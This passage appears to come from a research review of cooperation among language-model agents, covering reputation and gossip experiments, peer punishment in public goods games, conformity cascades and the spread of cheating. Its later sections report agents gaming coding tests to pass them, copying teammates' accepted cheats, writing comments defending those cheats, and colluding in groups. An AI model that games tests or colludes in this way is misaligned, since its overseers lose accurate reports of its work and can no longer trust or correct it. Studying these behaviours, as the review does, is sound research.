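An agent has no future business to protect if its operator will retire it after the current job. The operator may still have future business to protect, which is another reason to attach the reputation record to the operator.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, proved a similar condition for an endless donor game in which agents alternate between giving and receiving. If all records are public, cooperation can be stable when agents value next round's payoff at least c/b times as much as this round's. If the benefit is twice the cost, they must value it at least half as much. If donors know records only some of the time, they must know them more often the less agents value next round's payoff. With the same benefit and cost, donors must know records more than 56% of the time if next round's payoff counts for 90% as much as this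 round's, compared with 50% if both count equally.

If everyone knows which round is last, self-interested agents have no reason to cooperate in any round. Nobody gains from helping in the last round, so a good record brings no benefit in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### An early test across generations

In December 2024, Vallinder and Hughes tested indirect reciprocity with models that are now old. Twelve agents, all running the same model, played 12 rounds of the donor game, and no two agents met twice. The agents did not know how many rounds there would be. Each started with 10 units, and recipients received twice what their donors gave.

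A donor saw what share of the recipient's wealth the recipient had last given away, and to whom. It also saw what that earlier partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps, so it could consider whether the recipient had given little to a generous agent or to a stingy one. After each generation, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents joined them, writing their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies.

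Over ten generations, average wealth rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation rose sharply in only three of five runs. The first generation in those three runs gave an average of 50% to 54% of its wealth, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may need to start above a threshold, though five runs are too few to establish one.

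When donors saw only one step of past behaviour, cooperation grew less among Claude agents, and the gains in some Gemini runs disappeared. In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. This option made the Claude agents richer, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. The Gemini agents used it in 14.29% of encounters and became much poorer. The GPT-4o agents used it in 1.65%, with little effect on their wealth.

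Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that biased rewriting, rather than selection, caused these changes. When revising existing strategies, Claude may tend to make them more generous and GPT-4o less generous. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. A condition without selection, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues later used, would have measured this bias, but the experiment had none. However, more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of the best Claude run, which suggests that selection played some part.

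### Records and gossip

Later experiments directly compared agents with and without reputation. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had 20 agents running GPT-4o mini assess themselves and their partners after each encounter. The agents could also gossip and cut ties with partners they distrusted. The table shows how often agents cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, joined a voluntary energy-saving programme and completed investments successfully.

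| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little once agents kept records of their own encounters. About 90% of gossip in the energy-saving test was positive, so it carried few warnings about defectors. The effect of the records is harder to interpret, because agents also wrote assessments of their own reputations. Reflecting on how others saw them might have made the agents more cooperative even if none of them had used the records to choose partners.

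Zhu and colleagues tested gossip among agents that never met the same partner twice, so they could not learn about a partner from their own earlier encounters. After each donation decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor. The researchers instructed the agents to pursue their own long-term interest.

| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
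| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Results for Kimi, Qwen and Gemini varied widely across the five runs. Each agent made only four donation decisions, so the experiment does not show whether cooperation would last. In games where the agents knew when play would end, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, as the theory predicts, while some chat models kept cooperating.

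Zhu and colleagues then added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the other agents still earned more than the liars, because they compared the gossip with their own experience. Replacing messages with a bare 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation when agents had no agreed meaning for the numbers. Even with an agreed meaning, several models did worse than they had with messages.

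Reputation had a much smaller effect in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models in four social dilemmas. On a scale where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from full cooperation, agents scored 7% with no mechanism to support cooperation. Showing them a new partner's recent actions raised this to 32%. Agents scored 59% when they played the same partner repeatedly, 70% when they could delegate their moves to a mediator, and 80% when they could make binding contracts for payments between them.

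The result for reputation was weak even though the incentives supported cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperated gave up 1 and its partner gained 2, and each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, well above the 50% that cooperation requires. But a good record did not bring an agent more help, because agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

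Agents that also saw how their partner's earlier partners had behaved scored only 23%. The leading eight require this kind of information, but the margins of error are too wide to show that it lowered the score. Zhu and colleagues' messages contained judgements as well as facts, which may have helped agents agree on how to treat a defector. The two experiments also used different games and horizons, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the messages.

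### Recognising a liar

Gossip can help only if listeners discount dishonest sources. In its August 2026 study of multi-agent systems, Anthropic had an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. These overlapped, so its lies would eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports, but nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable.

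Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even as the scout lied more often, while accuracy with the Sonnet models fell as low as 62%. Newer models generally scored closer to an ideal listener that knew whom to ignore.

Too much suspicion of a lone source can also cause mistakes. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An agent that distrusted whoever disagreed with the majority would catch the lying scout, but it would also ignore a colleague with decisive evidence.

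The lying scout also faced three honest ones. If one operator controlled three of the four, it could make their false reports agree, and an agent that looked for contradictions would then mistake the honest scout for the liar.

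## Punishment by other agents

In a group, refusing to cooperate with a defector often harms everyone else too. *When Punishment Pays* gives this as the reason reciprocity breaks down among more than two players. Peer punishment, in which one agent gives up some of its own payoff to penalize another, can target the defector alone. It doesn't require an operator, but some agents must be willing to take that loss.

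### A small example

In a widely used version of the public goods game, each of four players receives 20 tokens per round, and every token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If all contribute everything, each earns 32. If one keeps its tokens, it earns 44 and the others earn 24. The players then see one another's contributions and can spend tokens on punishment, each of which removes 3 tokens from the target.

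Suppose that every punisher spends 3 tokens on a lone defector.

| Number of punishers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector earns | 44 | 35 | 26 | 17 |
| Cooperator that punishes earns | – | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Cooperator that does not punish earns | 24 | 24 | 24 | – |

Defection is unprofitable if at least two of the others punish, because the defector then earns less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. But if all three punish, any one of them could stop, save 3 tokens and still leave defection unprofitable. If two of them stop, defection becomes profitable again. Benefiting from punishment that others pay for is called second-order free-riding.

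In a large population that plays in random groups, a defector's advantage over a cooperator that does not punish is

12 − 27y

where y is the share of punishers. The 12 is the gain from keeping the tokens, and each of the defector's three companions removes 9 tokens if it is a punisher. Defection is therefore unprofitable if more than 44% of the population punishes. But a punisher earns 9x less than a cooperator that does not punish, where x is the share of defectors. As long as a few defectors remain or keep arriving, punishers lose ground to other cooperators, and once their share falls below 44%, defectors spread. A user who compared agents by their earnings would have no reason to choose one that punishes.

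A punisher can recover what it spends if the group stays together. It has to spend just over 4 tokens to cancel the defector's gain of 12. If the defector then starts contributing, each companion receives 8 more tokens per round, so the punisher recovers its spending in the next round. In the earlier game with 64 players, cancelling the gain from defection takes about 0.32 units, but a reformed defector returns only 0.03 units per round to each member, so recovery takes about ten rounds. In both games, each member would still prefer someone else to do the punishing, and the punisher gets nothing back if the defector does not change its behaviour.

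### How punishers might survive

*Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* lists conditions that overcome second-order free-riding in models, including selection between groups, voluntary participation and reputation.

Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson proposed the first of these in 2003. Groups that enforce cooperation may survive better than others, so punishment can spread if groups die out often enough. The example shows why this might work even if competition between groups is weak. Without punishment, cooperators in the large population earn 12 tokens less on average than defectors, however rare defectors are. A punisher earns only 0.09 tokens less than other cooperators when 1% of the population defects, so a small advantage for its group could make up the difference. The punisher's disadvantage grows to 4.5 tokens when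 half the population defects. Punishment could spread in a similar way among AI agents if companies replaced whole teams with a more successful rival's team, instead of replacing the lowest earner within each team.

Selection between groups better explains how punishment could last than how it could start. Boyd and Matthew (2007) describe how hard it is to establish punishment in a population of defectors. In the example, a lone punisher among three defectors contributes 20 tokens, gets back 8 and spends 9 on punishment, so it ends with −1 while each defector has 19.

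Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, found that punishment can become established if individuals can stay out of the game. According to *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, staying out must yield more than belonging to a group in which nobody contributes (20 tokens in the example), but less than widespread cooperation (32 tokens). As with pool punishment, the option to stay out lets cooperation start again after defectors have taken over, and punishers in the small new groups have few defectors to punish. EvoLudo's *Via Freedom to Coercion*, an online tutorial on the model, gives the climate as an example of a joint enterprise that nobody can stay out of.

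An agent can also recover what it spends on punishment by gaining a reputation for punishing, if others prefer to deal with agents that punish defectors. This cannot work if punishers are anonymous. If observers identify the punisher half the time, a punishment that costs 3 tokens is worthwhile when the resulting reputation is worth more than 6 tokens.

Groups could also punish members that fail to punish, but in a cooperative group, an agent that would never punish looks like all the others until somebody defects. Pool punishment, in which members contribute to a punishment fund in advance, reveals non-contributors in every round. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* reports that people who could choose between a pool and punishing defectors individually favoured the pool once they could also punish non-contributors to it, although this reduced the group's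 efficiency.

### Punishment among people

People often punish defectors even when they have nothing to gain. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* notes that they do so in anonymous, one-time encounters. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2000 and 2002.

Without punishment, people typically contribute about half their tokens in the first round and less in later rounds. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses 15% of the endowment, or 3 of 20 tokens, as the human benchmark for the tenth round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) puts people's final-round contributions at 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

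In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose in each round between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. Participants increasingly moved to the group with sanctions, even if they had avoided it at first, and by the final rounds 92.9% had chosen it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the average contribution as 18.3 tokens out of 20, with 1.66 punishments for every reward.

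Higher contributions do not necessarily leave a group better off. In the example, a lone defector costs the group 12 tokens, because the 20 tokens it keeps would have become 32 if contributed. If three punishers each spend 3 tokens on it, the group loses another 36, including the 9 they spend and the 27 they remove from the defector. The group gains only if the punishment prevents more than three later defections.

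*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with 7,100 people in 360 versions of the game. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80%. But average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what people earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everyone contributes fully. In a second wave, which repeated each version 8 to 12 times, the effect on earnings ranged from a 44% reduction to a 29% increase. The best single predictor of the effect was whether people could communicate, although its influence depended on other features, such as the length of the game.

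The price of punishing also affects contributions. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* tracked them over successive generations of participants. When punishing cost 1 cent, contributions stayed high. At 2 cents they fell and then recovered after three or four generations, and at 5 cents they were fairly low after nine generations.

Some people punish cooperators. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter showed in 2008 that the amount of this antisocial punishment varies between societies. One explanation is that free-riders who have lost tokens take revenge on the cooperators they hold responsible. Antisocial punishment weakens deterrence in the same way as an operator's false alarms do. If each cooperator loses 6 tokens to it, the others have to take more than 18 tokens from a defector, instead of 12, to make defection unprofitable.

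### Agents that choose whether to live with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their experiment, described earlier, on the 2006 study. All seven agents in a run used the same model, and each received a second allowance of 20 tokens per round. Members of the group with sanctions could spend it on rewards, which gave the recipient 1 token for each token spent, or on punishments, which took 3 away from the recipient. The agents could not communicate, and their labels changed every round, so none could take revenge on a particular agent or become known as a punisher.

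| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | – | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
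| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The four conventional models, which had no special training to reason before answering, built up and sustained cooperation. Contributions by o1-mini declined until they collapsed. The o3-mini model at its low and medium settings kept its contributions nearly fixed whatever happened. Both o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting.

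Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often free-ride. The results for the two o1 models and o3-mini at its high setting fit this conclusion, but o3-mini at its other settings rarely or never contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting come from one run each, compared with five for the others. All nine entries describe models available in early 2025, so they are weak evidence about today's reasoning models in general.

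The stated reasons for each contribution help explain the difference. The benefits of cooperation appeared in 92% of explanations from the models that sustained it, compared with 28% of those from o1-mini. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini's explanations included the argument that contributing nothing would earn it the most because no one could enforce cooperation. This standard argument for free-riding is correct for a player who cares only about its own earnings in that round.

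Punishment probably did not cause the conventional models to cooperate. Llama 3.3 70B gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues weakened punishment to remove 1 token instead of 3, Llama's average contribution stayed almost unchanged at 18.8 tokens, and o1-mini's was 6.1. These are single runs, but they suggest the penalty's strength made little difference to either model.

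Punishment could still reduce agents' earnings. At its high setting, o3-mini agents contributed an average of 12.6 tokens, which should have given each agent about 47.5 tokens per round, including the second allowance. They earned only 37. Rewards move tokens between agents, so punishment must have destroyed the other 10.5. The agents would have earned 40 each if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o almost never punished and had the highest average earnings, at 48.1 tokens.

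### Lower contributions with punishment

Teo and Bin Tareaf both compared models with and without punishment in the four-player game from the example. Teo used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older model family, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The table gives the average contribution in the tenth and final round.

| Parameters | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
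|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

Punishment affected the models differently from people partly because the models started with higher contributions. Without punishment, people's contributions fall so low that they can rise by 12 tokens. None of these models had that much room, since even the largest already contributed 8 tokens out of 20. But the difference in starting contributions does not explain why all six models contributed less with punishment than without it.

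Bin Tareaf tested twelve models that people can download and run themselves, including newer ones from the Qwen3 family. Punishment significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by up to 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished, and their contributions did not change.

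Falling contributions can also provoke punishment, so this pattern does not prove that punishment drove contributions down. Either way, the median model spent 2.5 tokens on punishment per agent per round, which removed another 7.5 from the targets. The total loss of 10 tokens is most of the 12 that each agent can gain from full cooperation.

A marketplace experiment also found that punishment did harm. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3 barter three kinds of goods. Each agent could produce one kind but benefited only from the other two, so it had to trade. An agent could cheat by taking its partner's goods without delivering its own. All the agents could talk and were instructed to care only about their own total payoff. From round 51, the researchers added programs that always cheated.

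| | First 50 rounds, before the cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mediator available | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut ties | 339 | 1,352 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Paid punishment, 1 to remove 3 | 189 | 685 |

Paid punishment produced the lowest average payoff of the eight conditions that Ng and Shen tested, excluding the payoffs of the programmed cheats. They blame second-order free-riding, in which agents leave punishment to others, but this cannot be the whole explanation. If agents had only done that, they should have earned about as much as agents that could only communicate. Agents in the paid-punishment condition earned 41% less even before the cheats arrived, so either some of them punished a good deal or the option to punish disrupted trade in another way. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

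### Why the mechanism may fail

Punishment raises contributions only if some agents give up their own resources to punish, they target defectors, and the defectors respond by contributing more. Language-model agents may fail at any of these steps.

Some models do not punish, including the two Qwen3 models. For Qwen3-8B this was harmless, since its agents contributed everything anyway. Other models may punish without much regard to how many points they lose by doing so. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models played an uninvolved observer who could spend up to 9 points to wipe out the earnings of a player who had divided points between itself and another player. The models' decisions followed their reported emotions more closely than the number of points they had to spend. Agents like these would be less prone to second-order free-riding, but they might keep punishing after it stopped being worthwhile.

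Agents may also punish cooperators. In Teo's experiment, the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave more punishment to agents that contributed more, while the 32-billion-parameter model mostly punished low contributors. Revenge does not seem to explain the punishment of high contributors, because the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation (between −0.13 and 0.12) with the punishment it gave in the next. Two of the models also punished high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished. But the pattern changed direction between model sizes and shifted substantially with the wording of the prompt, so Teo treats the finding as tentative.

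Punishing high contributors gives agents a reason to contribute less, so some of the decline in contributions could be a sensible response to the punishment. This cannot explain the decline for the 3-billion-parameter model, whose contributions fell most even though its punishment did not depend on how much an agent contributed.

Teo's explanation is that these models identify what kind of game they are playing, adopt a level of cooperation learned in training, and keep to it throughout the game. In the version without punishment, the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size, whereas people's fell. However, when a prompt specified what the others would contribute, the largest model gave about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token from them, much as people do.

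The agents may not have known that others had punished them. The contribution prompts that Teo reproduces give an agent's past contributions and earnings, but do not mention a punishment stage or any loss from it. If agents received the same prompts in the version with punishment, they could see a penalty only as an unexplained fall in earnings. This would help explain why they hardly retaliated. The program that read the agents' answers sometimes failed to find a number and recorded no punishment, so the true amount of punishment may have been higher than Teo reports.

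Models can respond to explicit penalties. In the purchasing experiment described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash returned to full compliance when the prompt announced a large fine and a likely audit. Peer punishment usually comes without such an announcement, so an agent has to infer from its losses what the others expect. An operator could make this easier by telling each agent how much it lost and for which action.

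The name of the penalty might also affect contributions. Teo described the same penalty to four of the models as a "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or assignment of "points". Harsher words did not consistently lower contributions, but the 14-billion-parameter model's final contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens with "points" to 10.7 with "punishment". In the three largest models, the gap between the highest and lowest contributions across labels was wider than the drop that Teo attributes to punishment itself. With "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed slightly more than it had without punishment. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, and Teo's view that it comes from the economic cost of punishment is hard to confirm.

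Other changes in wording had large effects too. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described the game as a community project, the share of decisions in which o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or less fell from 69% to 46% in a single run. Bin Tareaf found that reversing the order in which a prompt listed two actions reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points.

None of these public goods or marketplace experiments used the leading models of late 2026. Bin Tareaf's models were all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024. More capable models might detect penalties and identify their cause more reliably, but they might also be better able to work out that they gain by leaving punishment to others.

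These experiments also left out much of what could make punishing benefit the punisher. Agents in Teo's experiment and in Ng and Shen's did not learn who had punished them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents avoid sanctions but not the public goods game. None of the experiments replaced agents with higher-earning ones, so the results show how fixed groups behave but not whether punishers would spread. Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, described earlier, did include this kind of selection, but the option to punish made one model's agents richer and another's much poorer.

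## Agents that copy or join each other's misconduct

In most of the models so far, defectors became more common because successful agents replaced others or because users switched to agents that earned more. An agent can also start to defect because it sees others doing so. The share of agents that defect can then rise from a tenth to all of them within a few rounds, even if no agent is replaced and no user switches.

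### Thresholds and cascades

A simple model gives each agent a threshold, which is the number of others that must be defecting before it defects too. An agent with a threshold of 0 defects whatever the others do. Suppose ten agents share a codebase in which everyone can see who skips the slow tests, and their thresholds are:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first agent skips the tests. Every other agent needs to see at least two others skip them before it will do the same, so nobody follows. Now suppose one agent's threshold drops from two to one, perhaps because a user has given it an urgent deadline. That agent follows the first, the agent with a threshold of two then joins them, and the rest follow in turn until all ten skip the tests.

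The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5. A developer who tested the agents one at a time would find one defector in each group. Restoring the changed agent's original threshold of two after the cascade wouldn't reverse it, because that agent now sees nine defectors.

Language models respond to their peers less sharply than this. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how likely an agent is to adopt a belief for each number of believers among ten peers. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, fitted a curve to the choices of nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. An agent told what all the others think picks opinion A with probability

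½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where m is the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B, β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own bias towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent picks A 60% of the time, so support for A tends to grow. But if support for A starts below about 40%, conformity outweighs the bias toward A, and the group settles with about 97% supporting B. A group can therefore settle on a position that the same agents would have rejected if they had started evenly split.

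De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. On one question, 35 such agents changed the opinion of a group of 50, and the change lasted after they left. On the choice between renewable and non-renewable energy, the group returned to its original opinion even after 225 had joined and left. De Marzo and colleagues warn that small numbers of manipulative agents can cause lasting changes, but 35 is not a small number relative to a group of 50. The agents also had nothing to gain or lose from their answers, unlike agents deciding whether to cheat.

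### Copying, or choosing alike

Several agents can defect together without any of them copying another. Anthropic found that when 30 agents running the same model started work at once, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. The shared branch name probably reflects similar models in similar situations. The joint defection is harder to interpret because those agents could talk to each other.

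Similar choices are dangerous even when agents don't copy each other. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of defecting, and a service fails if at least five do. The service fails 0.16% of the time if the agents decide independently and 10% of the time if they always make the same choice, although the average number of defectors is one in both cases.

Copying and shared weaknesses also call for different remedies. Hiding one agent's misconduct from the others can prevent copying, but it doesn't fix a weakness they all have. Researchers can tell the two causes apart only by controlling what each agent sees.

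*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested whether a teammate's conduct affects cheating, using 420 teams of three agents. Each agent had a coding task in which one test contradicted the instructions, so it could pass every test only by cheating. A scripted fourth teammate admitted to cheating, said it had reported the faulty test, or stayed silent. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

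| Model | Silent teammate | Teammate reported the fault | Teammate admitted cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 45 | 98 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78 | 73 | 90 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 73 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 63 | 56 | 66 |

When a teammate admitted to cheating, the cheating rate rose by only about 3 percentage points overall. The GPT agents never read the message, and 86% of them had already written the answer that the faulty test expected before the teammate sent it. Four agents on such a team could therefore cheat independently, though an observer might suspect contagion. DeepSeek agents, by contrast, responded strongly to both a teammate's admission of cheating and a teammate's honest example, and the honest example changed their behaviour more.

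Some cheating agents also adopted their teammate's excuse. When the teammate admitted cheating and claimed that everyone cheats on broken tests, 13.7% of cheaters described cheating as normal, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. Several called it a rule of the team they had just joined.

### When one cheat is enough

Copying was much stronger in Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which describes 17 experiments on similar tasks. Agents could open a record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had marked each solution as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These records came from live teammates, so part of the gap may reflect teams whose problem tempted everyone. In a later experiment, Vaid chose the number of accepted cheats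 in the record:

| Accepted cheats in the record | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In the threshold model, about 44% of Luna agents had a threshold of 0 and another 52% had a threshold of 1. About a third of Terra agents had a threshold above 3. In a separate test, all 84 Claude Opus 5.5 agents that saw an accepted cheat reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat.

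Agents seem to copy cheating partly because it appears to be permitted. One sentence saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, although their instructions forbade it. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

A visible cheat also shows agents a method that works. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one in the record also cheated. Catching a cheat therefore helps less if other agents can still read the code.

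Cheating also carried over to new work. In the same conversation, agents went on to a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore remove much of what they have picked up from one another.

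Vaid then placed one permanent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Copying alone can't explain the initial 11%, which is about 21 of the 191 live agents in each network, because only six agents could see the planted cheater. Some probably cheated because they saw honest solutions fail, which raised cheating from 0% to 14% in another experiment. On a second problem, none of the agents cheated, so some cheats may not spread even in a network where others do.

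### Growth or decay

Whether copied cheating grows depends on how quickly honest work dilutes it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied chains in which each agent used the previous agent's passing solutions as examples. Suppose an agent sees k such solutions, and a small share x of them are cheats. Its chance of seeing one is about kx. If seeing one leads it to cheat successfully with probability θ, and an agent that sees none passes honestly with probability u, cheats make up about kxθ/u of the next set of passing solutions. From one step to the next, their share is therefore multiplied by

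R = kθ/u

Cheating dies out if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. With five examples and θ = 10%, R is 0.625 on tasks that honest agents solve 80% of the time, and 1.25 on tasks they solve 40% of the time. If the share of cheats starts at 1%, after six steps it would be about 0.06% on the easier tasks and 3.8% on the harder ones.

Hu and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, cheating increased in some of these chains, and comments defending the cheats became more common and more persuasive.

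Models differed widely in how readily they copied. When agents saw five examples from one trained cheater, about 73% of the solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 74% of those from Claude Opus 4.7 were cheats, compared with 16% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.2% for GPT-5.5. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again, it cheated in 15% to 25% of cases, depending on the number of examples. In Vaid's results, a Claude model ranked first, ahead of the GPT models, so neither experiment supports a general ranking of companies.

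Copying and selection can together spread misconduct. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating agent assign tasks to four coders based on their past work, test results and cost. Several coordinators chose the cheating coder more often than an otherwise similar honest one. If the coders share their code, giving the cheating coder more assignments also exposes more agents to a cheat they might copy.

A separate reviewer reduced the number of cheats that reached users, although reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. If R is 1.25, a reviewer stops the growth as long as it passes cheats less than 80% as often as honest solutions. Even a mediocre reviewer could do this if rejected code were hidden, but in Vaid's experiment it stayed in the record.

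### Drift through experience

Agents that learn from their own results may also abandon what they learned in training. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) calls this alignment tipping and tests it first in single agents, then in groups.

In the first test, an agent solved up to five easy maths problems and then a hard one. For each problem it could write Python code, which used 0.7 units, or reason without code, which used 0.2. The easy problems didn't require code, so reasoning without it was the better choice. Han and colleagues compared the model Qwen3-4B with two versions they had trained to use code appropriately. One training method, DPO, teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. The other, GRPO, rewards the better answers within a group of attempts.

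| | Used code on hard problems: no easy problems first | After five easy problems | Correct on hard problems: no easy problems first | After five easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 25% | 55% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59% | 29% | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57% | 17% | 59% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 47% | 32% | 25% |

The fall in code use is large for the three Qwen versions, but the evidence on accuracy is weaker because there were only 157 hard problems. Han and colleagues conclude that the trained versions were worse than the original model, but the DPO version solved only two fewer problems than the original, and the GRPO version eight fewer.

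The drift was also not clearly selfish. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 units, so paying the extra 0.5 for code was worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The agents seem to have drawn the wrong lesson from easy problems and earned less as a result. The lesson was in the conversation and the model itself hadn't changed, so clearing the conversation should remove it.

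In the group test, eight agents running Qwen3-8B decided in each of three rounds whether to collude, and then saw what everyone had done. If enough of them colluded, their capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% and the others lost nothing. When success required four colluders, 77% of the original model's agents colluded at first, compared with 57% after DPO training and 36% after GRPO training.

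Collusion then increased when success required two or four agents. When it required six or eight, early failures reduced collusion, often almost to zero. In one group of GRPO-trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

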